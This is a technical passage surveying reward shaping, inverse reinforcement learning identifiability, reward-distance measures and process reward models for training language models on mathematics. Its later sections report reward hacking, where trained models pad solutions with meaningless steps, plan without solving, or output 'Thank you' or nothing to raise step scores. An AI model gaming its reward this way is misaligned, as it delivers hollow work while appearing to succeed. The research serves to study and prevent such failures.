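Episodes in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents seldom score without an exploration bonus, are much longer than those in DoorKey, which last at most 640 steps. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping*, found that none of the earlier fixes matched plain random network distillation in this game. Agents whose bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode never scored, because the final deduction grew exponentially with the episode's length. Subtracting each bonus after one step was the best of the delays tested, but still did significantly worse than the plain bonus. Fading the bonus out by the middle of training worked well at first, but performance fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

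Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, adjusts the bonus only when it would change whether an action looks better or worse than average. It needs a critic that estimates the value of the task reward and the value of the bonus separately. Let A_E be an action's advantage for the task and A_I its advantage for the bonus,

A_I = F + γV_I(s′) − V_I(s)

where V_I is the value of future bonuses. With A = A_E + A_I, the program adds this correction to the bonus:

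- if A_E is negative: min(0, −A − ε), where ε is a very small positive number
- otherwise: max(0, −A)

For example, going left from state 2 of the corridor has a task advantage of −0.171. If novelty gives it a bonus advantage of 0.5, the total is 0.329. The program then cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.329, so that going left is once again worse than average. If the bonus advantage is 0.1, the total is already negative and the program leaves the bonus unchanged.

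The agent may thus earn more bonus from some policies than from others, which a potential would not allow, and it can keep receiving bonuses throughout training. Episodes don't need to end, and the bonus may depend on later actions. However, the proof requires exact values and a learning algorithm that settles only on "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing its action in a single state gives a policy that is strictly better under any mixture of the two.

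In practice, the values come from a critic, and a wrong estimate of A_E can make the program cut a useful bonus or raise a harmful one. This is most likely early on, when the agent has hardly scored. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a version that phases the correction in, from none at the start to full size at the end. Over 20 runs per method, this version performed best overall and was the only one they report as significantly better than the plain bonus (p = 0.038). The evidence is modest, given how many methods they compared.

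Halving the bonus made the phased-in version learn faster. Forbes and colleagues think the fading method did well early on because its bonus was shrinking towards a better size. The main comparison didn't include an agent with half the plain bonus and no correction, so it doesn't show how much a designer could gain just by choosing a better bonus size.

### Potentials over what the agent knows

A novelty bonus has no potential over physical states, but it can have one over a larger state that includes the agent's experience. *BAMDP Shaping* takes this approach with the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state consists of the physical state and the full history h of states, actions and rewards. A policy in this process is a complete learning algorithm, and an optimal one explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, given the prior probabilities of the possible environments.

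The value of such a state has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to an optimal learner that had not yet learned anything. The value of information is how much the history adds to that. Searching an empty part of a maze has a positive value of information because it narrows down where the reward can be. Watching a noisy TV provides plenty of information, but that information has no value if it doesn't help the agent earn more reward. A prediction-error bonus misleads the agent here because it rewards information regardless of its value.

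A potential φ over histories gives the shaping term

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

For instance, φ could be the number of different states visited since training began. The 1999 theorem extends to such potentials, so this shaping does not change which learning algorithms are optimal. That makes it suited to meta-reinforcement learning, where training produces a learning algorithm rather than a policy for one environment. In an experiment with simple slot-machine problems, this kind of shaping helped an agent learn an optimal strategy for exploring them.

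However, an optimal learning algorithm doesn't always find the best policy. In one of the paper's examples, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, and a neighbouring bush has a 10 percent chance of being better food. If γ is low enough, the optimal algorithm never checks the bush, and shaping that preserves optimality doesn't change this.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, the paper requires a potential that never decreases and has an upper bound, so it must eventually level off. In the corridor, the count of visited states before G can't exceed 3. Once the count reaches 3, every further step gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 whatever the agent does. If the return continues across episodes, as the history does, the shaping then no longer favours any action. More generally, for any margin ε, after some point in training a policy that is optimal with shaping has a task return less than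 ε below the best. The paper used this form to turn a curiosity bonus into one that resists the noisy TV, and to improve exploration in Mountain Car. The guarantee doesn't limit how long the potential takes to level off, so one with a high upper bound could still distract the agent for much of its training.

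## Why behaviour cannot separate reward from potential

So far the designer has known the task reward and added a potential to it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is unknown, and an algorithm observes an agent, often a person, to infer the reward the agent is pursuing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list uses ranging from understanding animal behaviour to teaching machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to write down as a reward.

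Such an algorithm cannot determine from optimal behaviour whether the demonstrator is pursuing R or R plus the discounted change in a potential, even with more demonstrations of the same kind. The 1999 theorem shows that both rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour.

### What a demonstrator reveals

Suppose a demonstrator in the corridor always walks right. The task reward explains this, but so does the task reward shaped with Φ(2) = 5, under which turning back in state 3 gives an immediate 4.5. Many other rewards fit too. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, with zero for G, and any positive penalty for each move to the left. Then let

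R̂(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γΨ(s′) − penalty

with no penalty for going right. Going right is now the only optimal action, and Ψ is the optimal value function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that this recipe covers every reward that fits an optimal demonstrator, up to changes that leave the average reward of each action alone. They assume that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the optimal actions. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit as well.

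A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more. In the common Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), so mistakes that lose more value are rarer. With β = 10, the demonstrator goes right 87 percent of the time in state 3 but only 69 percent of the time in state 1. An observer who knows β can turn these frequencies back into advantages. In state 3, for example, the less frequent action has an advantage of −ln(0.87/0.13)/10 ≈ −0.19. These advantages determine the penalties in the recipe but not Ψ, because shaping does not change advantages.

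Another common model assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the scale of the bonus is 1, the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

for any function c of the state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version of this formula in which c is the value function, so each choice of values goes with exactly one reward. The simplest choice is c = 0, which makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy itself (a reading that also applies to a language model's probabilities). This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, yet it contains nothing beyond a description of the behaviour. As *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) explains, demonstrations rank the actions within a state but do not compare one state with another.

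### Which data settle what

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence about a reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what each common source leaves undetermined about the reward, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arise. In the table, "S′-redistribution" again means moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

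| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal action values, Q* | S′-redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | S′-redistribution and any potential |
| Optimal policy | any change that keeps the same optimal actions |
| Exact returns of whole episodes | potentials that are zero in every starting state, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | potentials that are equal in all starting states, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
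| Noisy comparisons of fragments of episodes | rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | rewards of impossible transitions, positive rescaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps the order and signs of the rewards |

The rows about whole episodes follow from telescoping. Over an endless trajectory, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀), which comparisons cannot detect if Φ is the same at every starting state. A fragment can stop anywhere, so its total also includes the potential of its last state, and comparing fragments reveals the potential. Judgments from someone who never errs show only the order of the rewards. Noise helps because error rates also show how far apart the rewards are, as when a judge is right more often comparing 3 with 1 than comparing 2 with 1.

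Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. To compute an optimal policy in the same environment, every source in the table is good enough except noiseless comparisons of fragments. These give only the order of the rewards, which is not enough when outcomes are random. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 have the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5, but an even chance of 0 or 3 is better than a certain 1, while an even chance of 0 or 1.5 is worse.

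The assumption of a correct model is strong. Skalse and Abate point out, for example, that most algorithms assume exponential discounting, although a large literature suggests that people discount hyperbolically. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can also absorb beliefs and constraints that the model omits. In such cases, the true reward may not be among those that fit.

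### Swapping left and right

The ambiguity causes problems when the environment changes. Suppose an algorithm has inferred the corridor's optimal advantages and stores them as a reward table. Pressing "right" earns 0 in every state, and pressing "left" earns −0.081, −0.171 and −0.19 in states 1, 2 and 3. In the original corridor, an agent trained on this table walks straight to the goal.

Now swap the effects of the two buttons. An agent that keeps pressing "right" ends up against the wall in state 1, as far from the goal as it can get, and receives 0 on every step. To reach the goal from there, it would have to press "left" three times, at a cost of

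0.081 + 0.9 × 0.171 + 0.81 × 0.19 ≈ 0.39

No entry in the table is above zero, so the best policy is to press "right" forever.

A true potential difference would still be harmless. If the program calculates R + γV*(s′) − V*(s) from the state the agent actually enters, pressing "left" in state 1 gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while pressing "right" bumps the agent into the wall and gives −0.081. The agent then learns to press "left", because the theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including the swapped ones.

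The table no longer has this form. If T(s, a) is the state to which the button used to lead, each entry is

R(s, a, T(s, a)) + γV*(T(s, a)) − V*(s)

When the agent presses a button, the table adds the potential of the state that button used to lead to. When the agent then leaves the state it actually reached, the table subtracts that state's potential, so the two potentials no longer cancel. The table also still gives the goal reward for the button that used to lead to G.

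A large enough stored potential can by itself keep the agent from going to the goal. Suppose the program gives the goal reward correctly and stores only the shaping term. With Φ = V*, the walk from state 1 to the goal is worth 0.81 − 0.39 = 0.42, which is still better than staying at the wall. But the same behaviour is compatible with a potential of any size. With Φ = 3V*, the walk is worth 0.81 − 1.17 = −0.36, so the agent stays where it is.

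*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves a more general result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, an inferred reward can give an action any average value and still fit the data. In the original corridor, for example, "left" never leads from state 3 to G, so a reward of −100 for that transition would fit the data as well as any other. The result holds for all data that can be calculated from Q-values, including demonstrations.

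### Learning the reward and the potential separately

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the potential during learning. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from those of a learning agent, while the agent trains to be mistaken for the expert. The classifier's probability that a step is the expert's is

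D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where f is a learned function and π is the agent's policy. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier can only guess, so D is 1/2 everywhere and f equals log π(a|s). In the model with a bonus for unpredictability, this is the expert's advantage function. An unrestricted f therefore ends up as the kind of table that failed in the swapped corridor.

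Fu and colleagues instead give f two parts,

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and keep only g for use elsewhere. The second part can absorb a potential, and g cannot contain the advantages because it does not depend on the action. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, they prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals V* plus a constant.

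The proof also needs a condition on the environment. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and chains of these links must connect all states. The condition fails in a ring of four numbered rooms where the agent must move to a neighbouring room on every step. Odd rooms lead only to even rooms, and even rooms only to odd ones, so an extra reward of 1 in every even room does not affect behaviour and the algorithm cannot detect it. In a new environment where the agent could stand still, this extra reward would make it stay in an even room. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constant potentials are the only ones whose average discounted change in each state is the same for every action.

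In small random environments, AIRL recovered the true reward when its reward term g depended only on the state, and agents trained on that reward behaved optimally after the transition probabilities changed. When g could also depend on actions, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage, and agents trained on it did little better than random agents. In a maze where the opening in a wall moved from the left side to the right, AIRL consistently reached the goal only with a state-only g.

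A harder test disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Agents trained on the state-only reward scored 130 on average over five runs, compared with 316 for agents trained on the true reward and −59 for an imitation policy copied from the intact robot. However, the restriction lowers performance when nothing changes. On the running robot HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840.

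*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) later reported a less encouraging result. The researchers trained AIRL in a similar maze, then used its state-only reward to train new agents from scratch. Even in the original maze, the new agents scored −27.3, while the agent trained alongside the reward scored −5.4. The learned reward was apparently accurate only for the transitions its own agent had made. A potential left in g would not explain this failure, because potentials don't change the optimal policy as long as the environment stays the same.

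### Extra assumptions and extra environments

Economists who infer preferences from choices have long dealt with the same ambiguity by fixing part of the reward in advance. For example, they may assume that doing nothing always earns zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this approach. If a₀ is the action with the known reward of zero, the formula r = log π + c(s) − γE[c(s′)] requires

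c(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γE[c(s′) | s, a₀]

This is a Bellman equation for a policy that always takes a₀, so it has only one solution, which determines the reward. The algorithm can estimate the policy with an ordinary classifier and then solve the equation with standard methods for learning values.

In simulations with 40 actions, the mean squared error of the inferred reward was below 0.5, while an earlier method that learned mainly from steps where the demonstrator took a₀ had an error above 4. In these simulations a₀ did earn zero. If it had not, the equation would still have given a single reward, but the wrong one. The paper also proves that log π suffices as the reward for comparing policies under the same transition probabilities and discount factor. The assumption that a₀ earns zero matters only when one of these changes or when the reward itself is to be interpreted.

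A second remedy is to watch the demonstrator in more than one environment. Suppose the reward is a fixed table over states and buttons, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β acts in both versions of the corridor. If two tables both fit the behaviour, the difference between them must equal the discounted change in some potential c under the original layout, and in some potential c′ under the swapped one. Setting these two expressions equal for each of the three states and two buttons gives six equations, and their only solution is c = c′ = 0. The behaviour in both corridors therefore determines the whole table, although neither corridor is enough alone.

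A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's mass or friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore study which environments to collect demonstrations in. For each available environment, they calculate how strongly the expert's policy would respond to a small change in each part of the reward. A change that is potential-based shaping in one environment does not affect the policy there, but it may affect the policy in another.

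Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in every environment, then repeatedly chooses the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that after n rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In new environments, some error may remain however much data is collected. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the assumed model of noisy behaviour. If the expert departs from that model, there is an additional error. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to infer an equally transferable reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses a related idea in games, where the learner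 varies its own strategy to create different environments for the player whose reward it wants to infer.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Much reward learning now relies on human preferences instead of demonstrations. A person sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. The algorithm fits a function g to these choices by assuming that the probability of preferring the first segment is

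1 / (1 + exp(Σ₂g − Σ₁g))

where Σ₁g and Σ₂g are the sums of g over the steps of each segment. The usual assumption is that people compare the rewards within the segments, so that g is the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, consider what happens if people judge by regret instead, meaning how far each segment falls short of optimal behaviour.

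In the corridor, a step from state 1 to state 2 and a step from state 3 to state 2 both have a reward of 0. Most people would probably prefer the first, which makes progress. The regret model predicts this preference, because regret over a segment is minus the sum of its advantages, and the two steps have advantages of 0 and −0.19. If people judge this way, the same algorithm learns A*, and its users mistake it for the reward. Comparisons of fragments then cannot reveal any potential, although they looked informative in the table above.

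If the algorithm learns A* exactly, mistaking it for the reward is harmless in the same environment, because doing so amounts to shaping with Φ = V*. The discount factor no longer matters either, since the best future return is zero from every state.

The learned function is only an approximation, however, and comparisons of equally long segments cannot fix its overall level. Adding the same constant to every step changes both sums equally. In the corridor, suppose the constant is 0.2. Finishing from state 3 is then worth 0.2, but moving back and forth between states 3 and 2 is worth

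(0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.81) = 1

so the agent never enters G. This happens whenever the constant is above about 0.11. A negative constant has the opposite effect and makes the agent want to end the episode, even in tasks where it should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this with artificial preferences generated by the regret model in 90 small gridworlds. They compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that simply took the action with the highest learned advantage. Without discounting, they expected the agents using it as a reward to avoid ending the episode if the function's values around some loop added up to a positive number, and to seek the end if every loop's total was negative. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the predicted direction. When they shifted the learned function so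 that its maximum in every state was 0, the difference disappeared.

That shift could do harm if people were judging by reward. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest the milder remedy of letting segments continue past the end of an episode with steps known to earn zero reward, which gives the algorithm a fixed point of comparison. This remedy moved the maxima closer to 0 but did not remove the problem. Where the level was about right, the mistake even helped, since agents learned faster from the learned function than from the true reward.

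Because the preferences were artificial, these experiments show what follows if people judge by regret, but not whether they do. Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which the regret model fitted human choices better. They also apply the regret model to chatbots. Developers often fit a reward function to human choices between replies, then train the chatbot to maximise it for each reply, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the fitted function measures reward, but correct if it measures advantage.

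### Distances that ignore shaping

A researcher who has learned a reward may want to know how close it is to the true one. Training an agent on the learned reward and watching its behaviour can be misleading. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an algorithm that learns the ranking A, C, B. The agent goes to A and looks well trained, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the user's last choice. Comparing the two rewards number by number can also mislead, because shaping with a large potential makes equivalent rewards look very different.

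Their measure, EPIC, first puts each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently at random. To see why potentials vanish, put γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in place of R and write m for the average potential. The four terms become

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γ²m − γΦ(s′)] − [γm − Φ(s)] − [γ²m − γm] = 0

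The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. It ranges from 0 to 1, and multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change it, because the correlation stays the same.

In the maze experiment, a reward learned from reward labels had a distance of 0.036 from the true reward, and one learned from preferences had a distance of 0.069. Agents trained on either did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. AIRL's two rewards had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them did poorly. But the distance depends on which transitions are used to measure it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward with a false goal in a place that a randomly moving agent rarely visits. Its distance was only 0.017 when measured on such an agent's transitions, although agents trained on it failed. The distance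 rose to 0.40 when measured on a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

EPIC samples S and S′ independently, so it also evaluates rewards on transitions that cannot happen. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because such transitions may be possible in another environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward can be badly wrong on transitions unlike its training data, and uses the environment's real transitions instead.

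Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also use the real transitions. One of their standard forms is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

where V is the value function of some fixed policy under R, and S′ is now the next state that action a brings about. This is the policy's advantage function, which shaping does not change. The table shows it for going right in the corridor, using the policy that picks left and right with equal probability. The values for going left are the same with the opposite sign.

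| State | Task reward | Task reward shaped with Φ(2) = 5 | V* paid as a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.043 | −0.267 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.138 | −0.961 |
| 3 | 0.264 | 0.264 | −2.080 |

The next step divides each column by its length as a vector and measures the distance between the results, which is at most 2. The shaped reward is at distance 0 from the task reward. The reward that gives V* as a level is at distance 1.999, so it is almost the exact opposite of the task reward.

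Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on an agent's worst-case loss from preferring policies according to the wrong reward. EPIC guarantees neither bound under their definition of loss. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for EPIC when both used the same norm. Large environments require estimating the distance from samples, which can introduce substantial errors. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, though the estimates were still higher for rewards that really differed.

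A STARC distance applies to only one environment. The stored table of advantages has a distance of 0 from the task reward in the original corridor, but a distance of about 1 when left and right are swapped. EPIC would give a positive distance between the table and the task reward in either corridor, if its comparison covered every combination of state, action and next state.

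## Step rewards for language models

A language model that learns mathematics by reinforcement learning usually gets its reward from a program that checks the final answer, so the reward is as sparse as the one in the corridor. A process reward model also scores the intermediate steps. Its scores are often value estimates, and they can help or harm learning depending on how training turns them into reward.

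### Text as a decision process

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how text generation fits the usual reinforcement learning model. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the transition appends it to the text, so the environment is deterministic. An episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. Since every episode ends, γ is usually 1. For step rewards, treating a whole reasoning step as one action is convenient.

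If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process reward models that estimate this probability from those that judge whether each step is correct. The two can disagree because a correct step may not bring the solution any closer. Correctness labels often come from human annotators, as in the dataset PRM800K. A program can produce value labels by continuing a partial solution several times and checking the answers.

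Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, made eight such continuations from each partial solution and labelled its last step correct if any of them reached the right answer. Scores based on these labels rise with the true value but exaggerate it. For example, a partial solution with a one in four chance of success is labelled correct with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90.

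Some error is unavoidable, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a reward model must therefore score texts that were not in its training data, and that these texts become less like that data as the policy changes. Even a small rewording produces a new state, which helps explain why trivial edits can change scores considerably.

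### Sum, change and minimum

Suppose a process reward model scores every step of a solution 0.8. If training adds up the scores, a 10-step solution gets a total reward of 8 and a 40-step solution gets 32, even if the extra 30 steps contribute nothing. Each step's reward is the value estimate itself rather than the change in it, the same form of reward that kept the corridor agent from finishing. Pan and colleagues write the standard objective for step-level rewards as this kind of sum.

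Training can instead reward each step by the change in score from the previous step. These rewards add up to the last score minus the first. Training can also use only the lowest score.

| Scores of the steps | Sum | Last minus first | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 40 steps at 0.8 | 32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 10 steps rising evenly from 0.35 to 0.8 | 5.75 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 10 steps at 0.8, then one at 0.2 | 8.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

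Summing the step scores rewards even a bad step, since a score of 0.2 still adds to the total. Rewarding the change in score gives nothing for steps that leave the score unchanged. If the total is the minimum step score, an extra step can never raise it and may lower it, so a short response is the safest.

The minimum works well for correctness scores, because one false step can invalidate a derivation, but it works less well for value estimates. If the model has a 10 percent chance of success after the first step of a hard problem, the minimum stays at or below 0.1 even if the model goes on to solve the problem.

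### Why everything depends on the ending

In the corridor, the bonus for stepping right had no potential because the values it required contradicted each other. Text cannot produce such a contradiction. Every token makes the text longer, so no state ever recurs, and every text has only one history, namely its own tokens in order. We can therefore write any step reward F that depends only on the text so far as the change in a potential. Let the potential of the prompt be zero, and define the potential of each longer text s′ by

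Φ(s′) = [Φ(s) + F(s, s′)]/γ

where s is the text one step earlier. Rearranging gives F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the form the theorem requires. With γ = 1, Φ is just the total of the step rewards so far. The curl test of Jenner and colleagues has nothing to detect here, because two different texts never lead to the same text, so there are no diamonds.

Even a reward for padding is potential-based in this sense. If each step earns 0.8, the potential is 8 after ten steps and 32 after forty. This reward breaks only the rule about terminal states. For text, the guarantee therefore depends entirely on the potential at the end of the response, which must be zero at every ending or, if γ = 1, the same at every ending for a given prompt.

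Without discounting, the step rewards must therefore add up to the same total for every complete response to a prompt. Otherwise, training would favor the wrong response for some task rewards, as in the three-state counterexample.

A designer who rewards each step by the change in potential must decide what potential a finished response gets. Suppose the potential is a value estimate, which is 0.4 for the prompt, 0.6 after the first step and 0.9 after the second, and the third step finishes the solution. If the finished response has a potential of zero, the step rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.9. They add up to −0.4, as they would for any other response to this prompt. With a final reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the totals are 0.6 and −0.4, so the gap is still 1.

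It is also safe to give the finished text a potential of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, because this only adds a second copy of the task reward. Using the process reward model's own score for the finished text is unsafe. A wrong answer scored 0.9 would earn 0.6 more than a wrong answer scored 0.3, so training would reward persuasive mistakes. The first score in the sum must also be the prompt's score, because the score of the first step depends on what the model wrote.

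### Changes that no longer cancel

Suppose a mistake lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, and the model then corrects it, restoring the chance to 0.6. The changes of −0.3 and 0.3 cancel. If training clips negative changes at zero, the model receives 0 for the mistake and 0.3 for the correction, so deliberately making and correcting ten such mistakes earns a total reward of 3. The model can collect this reward repeatedly, as the circling bicycle did, because the score can return to an earlier value even though the text never returns to an earlier state.

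Normalising the changes can have a similar effect. If the average change in a batch is −0.02, subtracting it adds 0.02 to every step, so 50 empty steps earn a total of 1. Dividing all changes by one fixed number is harmless, but dividing by a spread that varies between steps can reward detours. Suppose a mistake changes the value by −0.3 and its correction by +0.3, and the spread is 0.3 at the mistake and 0.1 at the correction. After division, the changes are −1 and 3, so the detour earns 2.

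### Which rewards count towards a step

A potential that meets the theorem's conditions may have no effect on training. Many language models are trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Basic GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. A valid potential adds the same amount to the total reward of every response in the group, so subtracting the average removes it.

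Training can instead credit each step with all the rewards from that step onwards. With a potential of zero at the end, these add up to

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − Φ(text before the step)

The step cannot change the text before it, so the potential is only a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged.

Step scores change the direction of training when each step gets credit only for its own change in score, or for a few changes, as with a low λ in generalised advantage estimation. Errors in the scores then do not cancel. Several recent methods for language models assign credit this way, so the theorem does not cover them even where they use its formula.

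### Padding in practice

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. When they added the sum of the step scores to the reward for a right answer, the model wrote more and more steps. In one example it began with plausible one-line steps that scored above 0.9, then continued with meaningless ones that scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return reached 146. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 24.9 percent before training to 11.2 percent after one pass through the data. Normalising the scores only delayed the failure. Accuracy was 29.7 percent after two passes and 12.4 percent after five.

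A model rewarded for each step can raise its total reward by adding unnecessary steps. Clip, one of two proposed remedies, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces positive results with zero. Extra steps then can't increase the total, because each one adds either zero or a penalty. However, a high threshold penalizes long solutions. With a threshold of 0.9, ten steps that each score 0.8 receive a total reward of −1, while forty such steps receive −4.

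Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, and counts the last step's score as zero, so the rewards add up to the first step's score however long the solution is. This is the look-ahead advice of Wiewiora and colleagues with the negative of the score as the potential, but without the correction that preserves the optimal policy.

From any step onwards, Delta's rewards add up to that step's score plus the reward for a right answer. Each step before the last therefore gets credit for a high score from the process reward model. Gao and colleagues limited the possible harm by giving a right answer a reward of 5 and the scores a weight of 1. A better score can then outweigh a loss of at most 20 percentage points in the chance of success. With Clip and Delta together, accuracy rose to 31.4 percent, compared with 30.6 percent for training on right answers alone.

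### Using the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a different failure from training on summed scores. The process reward model, which was trained on the human labels in PRM800K, gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and sometimes negative scores to steps that carried it out, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. Performance collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent.

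They then used the minimum step score. Their program multiplies each score by a weight that increases as the score falls, so almost all the weight goes to the step with the lowest score. Every step up to and including that one has a return close to the lowest score, while later steps have a return close to zero. The steps before the worst one are partly responsible for it because they led the model there.

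Using the minimum kept training stable for more than 200 steps, but with no reward for correct answers, reward hacking still began at step 270. Scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect the fact that nothing follows. All the runs that used only step scores eventually failed in this way. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

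Cheng and colleagues encountered another failure when they subtracted the average step score of the other responses from every step. Solutions with more steps lost more in total, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step.

Checking the answer does not prevent every kind of padding either. In a run with doubled step scores, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still received the full reward because they ended with the right answer. Accuracy collapsed within five updates. The process reward model could not detect the repetition because its training data contained no examples of it.

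### Paying a step for its own progress

*Stop Summation* replaces the sum with a different objective. Other methods keep the change in value but use it as direct credit for each step. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a step's reward should measure how much the step changes the chance of success. It measures this chance with a separate policy, the prover, completing the solution instead of the model being trained. Using the model's own value would add little, because an accurate critic already supplies that signal.

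In text generation, the change in the prover's value equals the prover's advantage, because no random event comes between the action and the next state. With a fixed prover and the right treatment of endings, the summed changes would meet the theorem's conditions. The paper reports that searching for answers with these progress scores was over 8 percent more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient as searching with models that score only outcomes. The language model stays fixed during that search, so the result is not evidence about reward hacking during training.

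*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan et al., 2026) estimates the potential without a process reward model. It divides a solution into segments, has the model answer immediately several times at each boundary, and uses the fraction of correct answers as Φ. Each answer is limited to about 16 tokens, so Φ is the value of a policy that stops reasoning at that point. A segment that sets up a good method without revealing the answer may get no credit.

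Each segment's advantage is the final reward plus 0.3 times

γₖΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)

where γₖ falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Compared with the plain change in potential, the segment loses (1 − γₖ)Φ(sₖ₊₁). This works as a tax on length and is heaviest when the problem is nearly solved.

SHAPE deliberately breaks the theorem's conditions by varying the discount factor, γₖ. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that this alters the original policy, which they want because they prefer shorter solutions. They prove that every right solution has a higher total reward than every wrong one if the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5. At a weight of 0.3, the worst right solution gets 0.7 and the best wrong one gets 0.3. Discounting can also be too strong. A segment that raises the chance of success from 7/8 to 1 has a positive shaping reward only if γₖ is above 0.875, and performance collapsed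 when Ai and colleagues let γₖ fall as low as 0.7.

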